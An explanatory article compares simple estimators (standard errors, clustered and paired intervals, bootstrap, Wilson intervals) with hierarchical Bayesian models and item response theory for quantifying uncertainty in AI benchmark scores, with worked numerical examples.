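# Hierarchical Bayesian models, adaptive sampling and MCMC versus simple estimators in AI evaluations

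## What an evaluation score estimates, and where its uncertainty comes from

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, by running it on a set of tasks and scoring the results. The tasks may be exam questions with one right answer, programming problems that a test suite checks, or long assignments for an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools such as a command line. A fixed set of tasks is called a benchmark. Developers use benchmark scores to compare systems, and safety teams use them to judge whether a capability has reached a dangerous level. Every score is an estimate, because the evaluator sees a limited number of results and the system may do better or worse next time, so a score should be reported with its uncertainty.

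Evaluators have two broad ways to produce an estimate and its uncertainty. A simple estimator is an average, a difference or a proportion, with an interval that comes from a formula or from a bootstrap (recomputing the estimate on many random resamples of the data). A hierarchical Bayesian model describes how the results arose, with separate parameters for tasks, groups of tasks and AI systems, and yields a probability distribution for each parameter. Some evaluators also sample adaptively, choosing the next task or deciding when to stop based on the results so far. These methods can give different answers on the same data, sometimes only because they estimate different things.

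### One score, two estimands

An evaluation might have 100 items (questions or tasks) and 4 runs (attempts by the AI system) of each item. If 200 of the 400 runs pass, the score is 50%.

Runs of the same item can have different results. The review *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes this variation to random sampling of the system's output, hardware, the agent's environment and the evaluation procedure itself. Each item therefore has a success probability p, the share of passes in an endless series of runs. The evaluator cannot observe p directly and has only the results of four runs.

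An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis tries to estimate, and the 50% could be an estimate of either of two such quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, as AI 800-3) formally distinguishes them. Benchmark accuracy is the average of p over exactly these 100 items. Generalized accuracy is the average of p over the wider population of items that the 100 represent. An earlier guide, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), is also based on such a population. It treats the benchmark's questions as if they were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population".

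The best guess is 50% for both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but their standard errors differ. A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over imagined repetitions of the evaluation. Each repetition makes 400 new runs, using the same 100 items for benchmark accuracy and 100 newly drawn items for generalized accuracy.

The formulas follow in a few steps. Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. A single run of an item then has variance p(1 − p), and the average of K independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/K. Write W for the within-item variance, the average of p(1 − p) over the items, and B for the between-item variance, the variance of p from item to item. With n items and K runs of each, the score has

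- variance W/(nK) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy;
- variance (B + W/K)/n as an estimate of generalized accuracy.

The standard error is the square root of the variance. B does not appear in the formula for benchmark accuracy because the items are fixed, so differences in their difficulty add no uncertainty to the benchmark's average.

Suppose half the items have a success probability of 0.95 and half 0.05. Then W is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Every p lies 0.45 from the mean of 0.5, so B is 0.45² = 0.2025. For the same 400 results, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is √(0.0475/400), or about 1.1 percentage points, and the standard error for generalized accuracy is √((0.2025 + 0.0475/4)/100), or about 4.6 points.

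### Intervals and coverage

A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The multiplier comes from the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In the example, the interval runs from about 48% to 52% for benchmark accuracy and from about 41% to 59% for generalized accuracy.

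Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. A 95% interval should do so in 95% of repetitions, where the estimand determines what counts as a repetition. The narrow interval from the example has a coverage of about 36% if it is presented as a range for generalized accuracy. The wide interval almost always contains the true value if it is read as a range for benchmark accuracy, which is also a failure because it hides differences between systems that the data could have shown.

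NIST's announcement of the report illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. The usual interval, computed from the standard deviation of the item results divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of AI systems differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A tempting shortcut is to pool the 400 runs as if they were 400 separate items. The pooled formula gives √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 points, which is right for neither estimand. It also gives 2.5 points whatever the items are like, as long as the score is 50%:

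| Success probabilities of the items | B | W | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Pooled formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 0.203 | 0.048 | 1.1 points | 4.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| All 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

Pooling is correct only in the last row, where all items are equally hard. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the extreme case for a comparison of two systems. If each system repeats its own answers exactly on every run, further runs add no information, but a test that counts them as independent can make any observed difference look as significant as desired by adding runs.

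Real benchmarks can look much like the first row. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 AI systems five times each on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site of automatically graded programming exercises. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. For the median system, the pooled interval was about 2.05 times too narrow for generalized accuracy and 1.96 times too wide for benchmark accuracy. These figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature (the setting that controls how random a system's output is), and Zhou and colleagues warn that W depends directly on temperature.

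Agents seem to be less consistent from run to run. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran systems up to 64 times per item on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning. They report the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), which is the share of single-run variance that comes from differences between items. It is 0.81 in the worked example, and Zhou and colleagues found a median of 0.74. On GAIA it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value, for GPT-4o on the hardest level, is a rough estimate because that level has only 26 items. The paper's recommended standard error uses the pooled formula, which divides by the total number of runs as though all were independent. Its later variance decomposition keeps the between-item term and is the correct one for generalized accuracy.

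### What more runs can and cannot do

To estimate W, Zhou and colleagues compute r(1 − r) × K/(K − 1) for each item, where r is the item's observed pass rate, and average over the items. The factor K/(K − 1) corrects for r(1 − r) understating an item's variability when there are few runs. They then estimate B as the variance of the observed pass rates minus W/K. With one run per item, the correction divides by zero, and there is no way to tell an item that always passes from one that happened to pass. The narrower standard error for benchmark accuracy therefore can't be computed from a single-run evaluation, but a valid one for generalized accuracy can, because the spread of the item results includes both B and W.

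Tasks with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between runs of the same question and how much they vary between questions. NIST's announcement mentions a group of AI systems that averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other with judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. The systems were more consistent from run to run on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions.

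The split determines how much extra runs reduce the standard error. In the worked example, unlimited runs on the same items would reduce the standard error to zero for benchmark accuracy, but only from 4.6 points to 4.5 for generalized accuracy. Using the same 400 runs on 400 different items, one run each, would reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy to 2.5 points. Mustahsan and colleagues show that when B is five times W, 100 items with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 items with 40 runs each.

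That comparison ignores the cost of creating items, which is seldom zero. Zhou and colleagues show that if creating an item costs c and a run costs g, the variance for generalized accuracy at a given budget is lowest when K, the number of runs per item, is √(Wc/(Bg)). With the example's values of W and B, four runs per item is best only if creating an item costs about 68 times as much as a run.

Neither standard error covers every source of error. Generalized accuracy assumes that the items resemble a random sample from some population, but benchmark builders rarely sample at random. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the most recent problems available, and they call it an idealisation to treat their own data as a sample from a population. The standard errors also do not account for items that leaked into training data, or for a population that differs from the one a reader has in mind.

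### Bayes' rule with one proportion

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time. This does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, although *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people commonly read it that way. Assigning that probability requires a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity, and rescales the product to sum to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution after the data.

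Suppose an AI system attempts an item ten times and passes seven times, and its success probability p on that item is unknown. Under a uniform prior, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally plausible, so the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood of 7 passes and 3 failures, which is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³. This posterior is a Beta(8,4) distribution. In general, a Beta(a,b) prior becomes a Beta(a + s, b + f) posterior after s passes and f failures, and the uniform prior is Beta(1,1).

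The mean of Beta(a,b) is a/(a + b), here 8/12 or 0.67. The raw proportion is 0.70, so the prior moves the estimate slightly towards 0.5, as adding one pass and one failure to the data would. The central 95% of the posterior, from 0.39 to 0.89, is a 95% credible interval. Given the prior and the model, p lies inside it with probability 95%. The central limit formula gives an interval of 0.42 to 0.98 for the same data.

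The prior can matter much more than this. Suppose an analyst expects about 20% success based on earlier systems and uses a Beta(2,8) prior, which counts as much as ten runs. The same seven passes in ten now give Beta(9,11), with a mean of 0.45. Whether the prior improves or distorts the estimate depends on how good the past knowledge was. With 100 items, the analyst can estimate the distribution of success probabilities across items from the results, instead of fixing the prior in advance. This makes the model hierarchical and leads to partial pooling, in which each item's estimate also uses the results from the other items.

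### The structure of evaluation data

The example had two levels, runs and items, but real data usually have more. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes repeated runs within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, with several AI systems attempting the same items. A subdomain may be a family of closely related tasks, such as variations on one software bug. Items in a family tend to be hard or easy together, so 100 items from ten families provide less information about new families than 100 unrelated items would. The formula (B + W/K)/n assumes independent items and therefore gives too small a value for such data. Clustered standard errors and hierarchical models are two ways to correct this.

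When an evaluation groups items into domains, the overall score also depends on how they are weighted. Luettgau and colleagues evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and it scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Averaging over all items gives about 78%, while averaging the two domain scores gives about 65.5%, close to their hierarchical model's estimate. They describe the higher figure as an overestimate, but it seems fairer to say that the two figures estimate different quantities, since the first weights every item equally and the second weights every domain equally. A simple average of the domain scores gives the second without any modelling.

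AI systems are not nested in the hierarchy, because they usually all attempt the same items. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) represents the data as a response matrix with a row for each system and a column for each item. For agents, a row is a combination of an AI model and its scaffold, the surrounding software that provides tools and handles errors. The matrix often has missing entries. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, it is 88.8% full because older systems never attempted the newer problems, so the plain averages of an old and a new system cover different sets of items.

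Repeated runs do not capture some sources of variation at all. Truong and Koyejo list the wording of the prompt, the judge who grades an open-ended answer, and unannounced updates to the system behind an interface. If all four runs of an item use the same prompt and judge, W does not include the variation that a different prompt or judge would introduce. Only an evaluation that varies the prompt and the judge can measure their effect.

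### Few items, at a high price

These problems are most severe in agent evaluations. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents up to three hours for each of 77 tasks. A run on one task costs about $48 on average across 15 AI systems, and one pass through the whole benchmark with the most expensive system, GPT-6 Astra, costs about $30,581 at list prices. With one run per task, GPT-6 Astra nearly or fully completed 37 of the 77 tasks (48%). The standard error for generalized accuracy is about 5.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 37% to 59%. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many tasks, which means building about 230 new ones.

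Other agent benchmarks are of similar size. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks with five attempts per agent, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). The same paper puts the cost of 242 agent evaluations on another leaderboard at about $46,000. Luettgau and colleagues expect evaluations with fewer than 20 to 30 data points to become more common as costs rise. Data can also be scarce outside agent evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues give the examples of the mathematics competition AIME, which has 15 problems, and specialised benchmarks that need experts to label them. When a benchmark has few items, evaluators often run each item several times. *When LLMs get significantly worse* reports that one widely read index used ten runs of each of the 30 items in AIME25 and one run of each of the more than 12,000 items in MMLU-Pro. The repeated runs give a more precise estimate of accuracy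 on those 30 problems without adding new ones.

The choice between a simple estimator and a Bayesian one would matter far less with thousands of items. For 700 passes in 1,000 independent trials, the central limit formula and the uniform-prior posterior both give an interval from about 67% to 73%. For 7 passes in 10, their upper ends were nine points apart, and an evaluation of 20 or 80 costly items is much closer in size to 10 trials than to 1,000.

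## The case for simple estimators

Defenders of simple estimators hold that a mean with the right standard error is enough to answer most questions in an evaluation. It needs few assumptions about how the results arose, and anyone with a table of item scores can recompute it in a spreadsheet. The current debate began in November 2024 with Miller's guide, written at Anthropic. The company's summary, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), condenses the guide into five recommendations: compute a standard error from the central limit theorem, adjust it for related questions, reduce the noise within each question, compare AI systems question by question, and work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs.

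Miller took these methods from the existing literature on experiments in other sciences, which evaluators had largely ignored. Many still ignore it. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

### Standard errors for independent and related items

For n items with scores sᵢ and a mean score of s̄, the standard error is

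√( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

When every score is a pass or a fail, the standard error for generalized accuracy is almost exactly √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), where s̄ is the mean score and n is the number of items. Miller recommends printing it in parentheses below each score, along with the number of items. A reader can then compute an interval and compare two systems from separate reports, because the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

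It is too small when items come in families, such as several reading questions about one passage. The clustered standard error corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of items in the same family:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j that share a family. If a system tends to pass or fail the items of a family together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If results within families are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the plain standard error returns.

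Suppose 100 items come from ten families of ten, and a system passes nine items in each of five families and one item in each of the other five. The score is 50% and the plain standard error is 5.0 points. The clustered standard error can be calculated by adding up the deviations from the mean within each family, which gives +4 for five families and −4 for the other five. The squares of these totals sum to 160, and √160/100 is 0.126, or 12.6 points. The 100 items provide about as much information as 16 independent ones.

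Corrections on real data can be as large. Miller found in results from Anthropic's models that accounting for clustering raised the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in many languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. He concluded that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading benchmarks were probably too narrow.

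*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which extends Miller's methods to more than two systems, gives a reason to prefer his clustered standard error to a hierarchical model. Some passages may have nearly redundant questions while others don't. The clustered standard error takes the resulting variance directly from the data, whereas a hierarchical model usually describes the differences between families with a single variance, which is an average over unlike families.

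### Repeated runs and paired differences

If a system attempts each item several times, Miller uses the average of an item's runs as its score. When the items' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each item four times instead of once halves the variance of the overall score, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. For multiple-choice questions that the system answers without reasoning first, an evaluator can eliminate the noise between runs by scoring the probability that the system assigns to the correct answer.

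Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get the same result with less compute. If success probabilities on true/false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between items is 1/12. At temperature zero, the system always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1 and this variance rises to 1/4. A single run of each item is then no more precise than before, and further runs no longer help.

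Readers often care less about a score than about which of two systems is better. When both systems attempt the same items, subtracting their scores item by item removes the difficulty that the items have in common. Suppose systems A and B each attempt 100 independent items once, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 45 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 35 |

System A scores 60% and system B scores 50% on the same 100 items. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of √(0.24/100 + 0.25/100), or 7.0 points, and an interval for the difference from −3.7 to 23.7 points. A paired analysis uses the difference on each item, which is +1, −1 or 0. These differences have a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.19, so the standard error is √(0.19/100), or 4.4 points, and the interval runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. The paired interval excludes zero even though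 the systems' separate intervals overlap (50% to 70% for A and 40% to 60% for B).

Pairing helps because the two systems' item scores are correlated, with a correlation r of about 0.61 here. The squared standard error of the difference is SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B, so readers can recompute the comparison without the item-level data if a report includes r. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks. Pairing also works well with repeated runs. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, a system with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points from a single run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a difference at 1 to 2 points with pairing and averaging over runs.

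Miller's fictional example shows how this can change a decision. A system called Dreadnought leads another, Galleon, by about 3 points on two of three benchmarks and trails by 2.5 points on the third. After pairing and clustering, only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, because the third benchmark has 5,000 items.

Leaderboards can't easily take advantage of pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* notes that the precision of a comparison depends on which two systems are compared, so a single error bar per system cannot in general be right for every comparison on the list.

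### How many items a comparison needs

Power analysis starts from the difference that an evaluator wants to detect and works back to the number of items:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference of interest and V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. The value 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ. In Miller's example, V is 1/9 and δ is 3 points, which requires about 969 items. He therefore suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 items.

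That example assumes no variation between runs. If each system instead makes one pass-or-fail run per item, Miller's other assumptions make V equal to 4/9, and the requirement rises to almost 3,900 items. With 198 items, increasing the runs per item from one to ten would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. An agent benchmark with 77 tasks and one run per task could reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more. Evaluators can calculate these figures before running anything, which is a large part of the appeal of closed formulas. The software library *evalci* (2026) makes the formulas easier to apply. It calculates power and clustered standard errors, and it adjusts significance tests when an analyst compares many pairs of systems.

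### The bootstrap over items and over families

The bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. A program draws n items at random from the n in the evaluation, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the estimate on this resample, then repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. If items have several runs, the program includes all the runs of each item it draws.

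For a plain average of many items, the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary there. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics without a simple formula, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct.

When items come in families, resampling single items wrongly treats them as independent, as the plain standard error does. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole families instead. The hierarchical bootstrap, which fits no hierarchical model despite its name, also resamples the items within each chosen family. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how AI systems reason in games, many trials share a prompt and a game history. Its cluster bootstrap intervals were a median of 4.1 times wider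 than intervals that treated the trials as independent, and 7.6 times wider for the estimate that pooled all systems.

A bootstrap resamples only the results it has, which makes it unreliable in small samples. In simulations with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every setting. For paired pass-or-fail data, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage even at 100 items. One smoothed version maintained its coverage on graded scores, but its intervals became too wide as the samples grew.

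### Twenty passes in twenty

The main criticism of Miller's approach comes from Bowyer and colleagues, who argue that the normal approximation fails below a few hundred items. The failure is easiest to see when a system passes 20 of 20 independent items. Since s̄(1 − s̄) is then zero, the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 20 results had settled the matter. The bootstrap gives the same answer, because every resample consists of 20 passes. Other methods give sensible lower bounds:

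- The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but takes the standard error from each candidate value p, and not from the estimate. It contains every p for which the distance between s̄ and p is at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When all items pass, the lower bound simplifies to n/(n + 1.96²), here 20/23.84 or 0.84.
- The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains every p that an exact binomial test would not reject. Its lower bound is the p at which 20 passes in 20 would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving p²⁰ = 0.025 gives 0.83.
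- A uniform prior gives a Beta(21,1) posterior. The central 95% credible interval starts where p²¹ = 0.025, which is at 0.84.

The same numbers apply to rare failures. A safety team that sees no dangerous behaviour in 20 independent scenarios cannot rule out that it occurs about 16% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues tested how often such failures matter. In their basic design, they drew 100 success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). The normal and bootstrap intervals had coverage well below the intended level in the smaller samples. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals had coverage close to that level, and the exact interval was somewhat too wide.

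They plot coverage as curves without printing percentages, but for a given number of items the binomial distribution yields exact figures. These are the coverages of 95% intervals with 20 items:

| True success probability | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.95 | 64% | 92% | 98% | 92% |

When the true pass rate is 0.50, the choice of method makes no difference to coverage. When it is 0.95, 36% of evaluations end in 20 passes out of 20, and the normal interval then has zero width and misses the true value. The problem is therefore worst for systems that score near the top or bottom of a benchmark. In simulations reported in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), the normal interval also often had coverage below 90%, and sometimes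 60% or less, when success rates were high and there were fewer than 50 cases.

### Families and pairs in small samples

Miller's clustered standard error also relies on the central limit theorem, but it treats families rather than items as independent. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated evaluations of 10, 30, 100 and 300 items in families of five, so the smallest had only two families. Clustered normal intervals and the cluster bootstrap both had lower coverage than intended in the small samples. Only a Bayesian model of the families had the right coverage at every size.

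That model is small and hierarchical, but does not need MCMC. Each family's success probability varies around an overall probability θ, and a second parameter, d, controls how much. Some algebra removes the family probabilities, leaving only θ and d unknown. The program draws 10,000 pairs of values from the prior, weights each pair by the probability it gives the observed results, and resamples the pairs by weight. This technique, importance sampling, takes about a dozen lines of code.

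For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues drew a success probability for each system and a correlation between −1 and 1 for the two systems' results. In small samples, the paired normal interval again had coverage far below the intended level, while intervals from a Bayesian model of the pairs, also fitted by importance sampling, had coverage close to it.

They recommend the Wilson or uniform-prior interval for a single score, and Bayesian intervals for differences between systems and for items in families. They agree that the normal approximation usually works when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to use, no worse for large benchmarks and much better for small ones.

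The main simulations favor the Bayesian intervals because they draw the true success probabilities from the same uniform distribution that the analysis uses as its prior. An exact posterior with the correct prior has the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with other distributions and with fixed success probabilities. For single scores, the mismatched prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide in very small samples, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of items grew. These results support their case against the normal interval but don't show that the replacement has to be Bayesian.

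For paired comparisons, a closed formula may be enough. Arawjo compared the Bayesian paired method with an interval that Bonett and Price published in 2012. The Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage and better control of false positives, and the Bayesian method did worse beyond about 125 items. The Bonett-Price interval is the paired normal interval with one imaginary item added to each of the two cells where the systems disagree. In the example with 100 items, the counts of 15 and 5 become 16 and 6 out of 102, and the interval runs from 1.0 to 18.6 points. This is nearly the same as the interval without the added items, because the normal interval already works fairly well with 100 items and a middling score.

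Closed formulas exist for families too, although Bowyer and colleagues knew of none that was readily available. Anglin first computes an effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same variance. In the example with ten families it was about 16. Anglin then corrects for the small number of families by multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the multiplier from Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of families. With ten families t is 2.26, which reduces 16 to about 12. This number replaces n in the Wilson formula.

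Anglin tested the method on simulated text classifiers, where each "family" was a set of texts by the same author. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, a simplified Wilson interval had coverage of 94.7% with both corrections and 93.0% without the second. A cluster bootstrap reached 91.7%, even with imaginary data added to stabilise it. The simulations used only one within-author correlation, a weak one of about 0.1, so they provide little evidence about families whose items nearly all pass or fail together.

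### Where closed formulas run out

Evaluators can thus solve much of the small-sample problem in a spreadsheet, without a hierarchical model or MCMC. With 20 to 100 items, they can use the Wilson interval for a score and the Bonett-Price interval for a paired difference. With a reasonable number of families, the adjusted Wilson interval is a plausible choice.

An evaluation with only two or three families provides almost no information about how much families differ, so a formula that estimates this variation can be badly wrong by chance. A Bayesian interval does not solve this problem, because it depends heavily on the prior for the variation.

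Estimates for single items are also weak when each item has only a few runs. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) gives every item its own uniform prior, which yields closed formulas for benchmark accuracy and its uncertainty. The method ranks systems in the same order as the plain average, but its estimates can be far off because each item's estimate becomes (passes + 1)/(runs + 2). With four runs per item, a system that passes 90% of its runs gets an estimated accuracy of 77%. Partial pooling would pull the estimate less towards 50%.

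Results for individual categories of a benchmark have a similar problem. Bowyer and colleagues note that some categories of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had fewer than three problems. Even if a category has five problems and a model solves four, the Wilson interval runs from 38% to 96%. The interval has reasonable coverage, but it is too wide to show whether the model is strong or weak in that category. Narrowing it requires more problems or information from other categories, and a simple estimator uses only the category's own results.

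## The case for hierarchical Bayesian models

Results on five problems provide little information about a system's ability in a category, but the system has usually attempted many other problems, and a hierarchical model uses those results too. Luettgau and colleagues argue that this suits the nested structure of evaluation data, and they call analyses that ignore this structure "flat". A flat analysis can either estimate a small category from its own few results or merge it with everything else. Partial pooling in a hierarchical model falls between these extremes, and the data determine how close it comes to either.

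The gain should be largest when data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues also argue that evaluators who extract more information from each result can run fewer costly tasks.

NIST takes a similar position in its report AI 800-3, which demonstrates generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs). These are regressions for outcomes such as pass or fail, with group effects drawn from a common distribution. A GLMM with priors on its parameters is a hierarchical Bayesian model, but an analyst can also fit a GLMM without priors by finding the parameter values that make the data most probable. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, other fields have long used GLMMs but AI evaluators seldom do. NIST wants evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions.

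### How partial pooling works

Suppose an evaluation has many families of tasks. The average success rate is 0.25, and the families' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.15. The system passes 3 of 4 tasks in one family and 30 of 40 in another, so its raw rate is 0.75 in both.

There are two pieces of evidence about a family's true rate p. Its raw rate r varies around p with a sampling variance v. The other families suggest that p lies near the average μ, with a between-family variance τ². If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to

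exp(−(r − p)²/(2v)) × exp(−(p − μ)²/(2τ²)).

The posterior peaks where the two terms balance, which is where (r − p)/v = (p − μ)/τ². Solving for p gives the estimate

μ + w(r − μ), with w = τ²/(τ² + v).

The shrinkage weight w is the between-group variance divided by the sum of the between-group variance and the sampling variance. At w = 1 the estimate is the raw rate, and at w = 0 it is the common average. For m independent tasks, v is about 0.25 × 0.75/m, if the group average stands in for each family's unknown rate:

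| Result | Sampling variance v | Weight w | Estimate | Standard error of raw rate | Standard deviation of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.0469 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.0047 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The smaller family's estimate moves much further towards the average because luck could explain its result. A family with a true pass rate of 0.25 produces at least 3 passes in 4 about 5% of the time, but almost never produces 30 passes in 40.

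Averaged over families, the raw rate has squared error v and the pooled estimate has squared error w × v. With four tasks, pooling reduces the typical error from 22 points to 12. But the pooled estimate can be far off for exceptional families. If a family's true rate is 0.75, the pooled estimate from four tasks will be about 0.41 on average. This is a concern for a safety evaluator looking for an unusual strength in one dangerous area.

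The normal distribution is an approximation here, since a success rate can't be below 0 or above 1. A Beta(1.83, 5.5) prior has the same mean and standard deviation and gives the posterior exactly. The estimates become (1.83 + 3)/(7.33 + 4), or 0.43, and (1.83 + 30)/(7.33 + 40), or 0.67. The other families therefore count as about seven extra tasks, which affects an estimate from 4 results much more than one from 40.

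### A model of the whole evaluation

A real evaluation has several systems, families and items, and the model must describe them together. An analyst can build it in five steps:

1. **Outcome.** System s passes item i in y of K runs, and y has a binomial distribution with success probability p.
2. **Link.** The model works with the log-odds, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 50%, 73% and 88%. Any number is a possible log-odds, so adding up effects can never give an impossible probability.
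3. **Effects.** For an item in family f, logit(p) = μ + aₛ + b_f + cᵢ, where μ is the overall level and the other terms belong to the system, the family and the item.
4. **Common distributions.** The system effects come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_system. The family and item effects have their own normal distributions, with standard deviations σ_family and σ_item.
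5. **Priors.** The overall level and the three standard deviations are unknown too, so each needs a prior. A common choice for a standard deviation is a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero.

Suppose μ is −1.1, which corresponds to a 25% chance of passing. A strong system adds 0.8, an easy family adds 0.5 and a hard item subtracts 1.2. The total is −1.0, so this system has a 27% chance of passing this item.

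The standard deviations control the pooling. If σ_family is close to zero, all families share nearly the same level, and if it is very large, each family's estimate depends almost entirely on its own results. The analysis estimates the standard deviations along with everything else. With 10 systems, 10 families and 100 items, the posterior is a joint distribution over 124 unknowns.

Hierarchical models can also include terms for other sources of variation. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes a model with a coefficient for the grader, which could be a human or an AI system. AI graders tend to favour longer answers and answers from related systems. With the extra term, a single analysis can estimate both how well the evaluated systems perform and how biased their graders are.

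### The link with item response theory

A model with only system and item effects can be written as logit(p) = θ − b, where θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams taken by people. A common extension, the two-parameter model, multiplies θ − b by a discrimination parameter for each item. The higher an item's discrimination, the more sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones.

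IRT can correct for differences in the items that systems attempted. According to *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), the average score on a subset of a benchmark depends on both the system's ability and the subset's difficulty. Suppose system A scores 73% on items of difficulty −1 and system B scores 50% on items of difficulty +1. The log-odds of these scores are 1 and 0. Adding the difficulties gives abilities of 0 for A and 1 for B, so B is stronger despite its lower score. Evaluators usually estimate the difficulties from the responses of other systems that attempted both sets of items. The 2025 paper instead trains a model to predict an item's difficulty from its text.

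The US government already uses this approach in official comparisons. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a method inspired by IRT to combine benchmarks from five domains into a single scale, on which a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a given task. A system with a 50% chance of solving a task would have a 75% chance with 200 more points and a 90% chance with 400 more. CAISI's assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also has an appendix on IRT.

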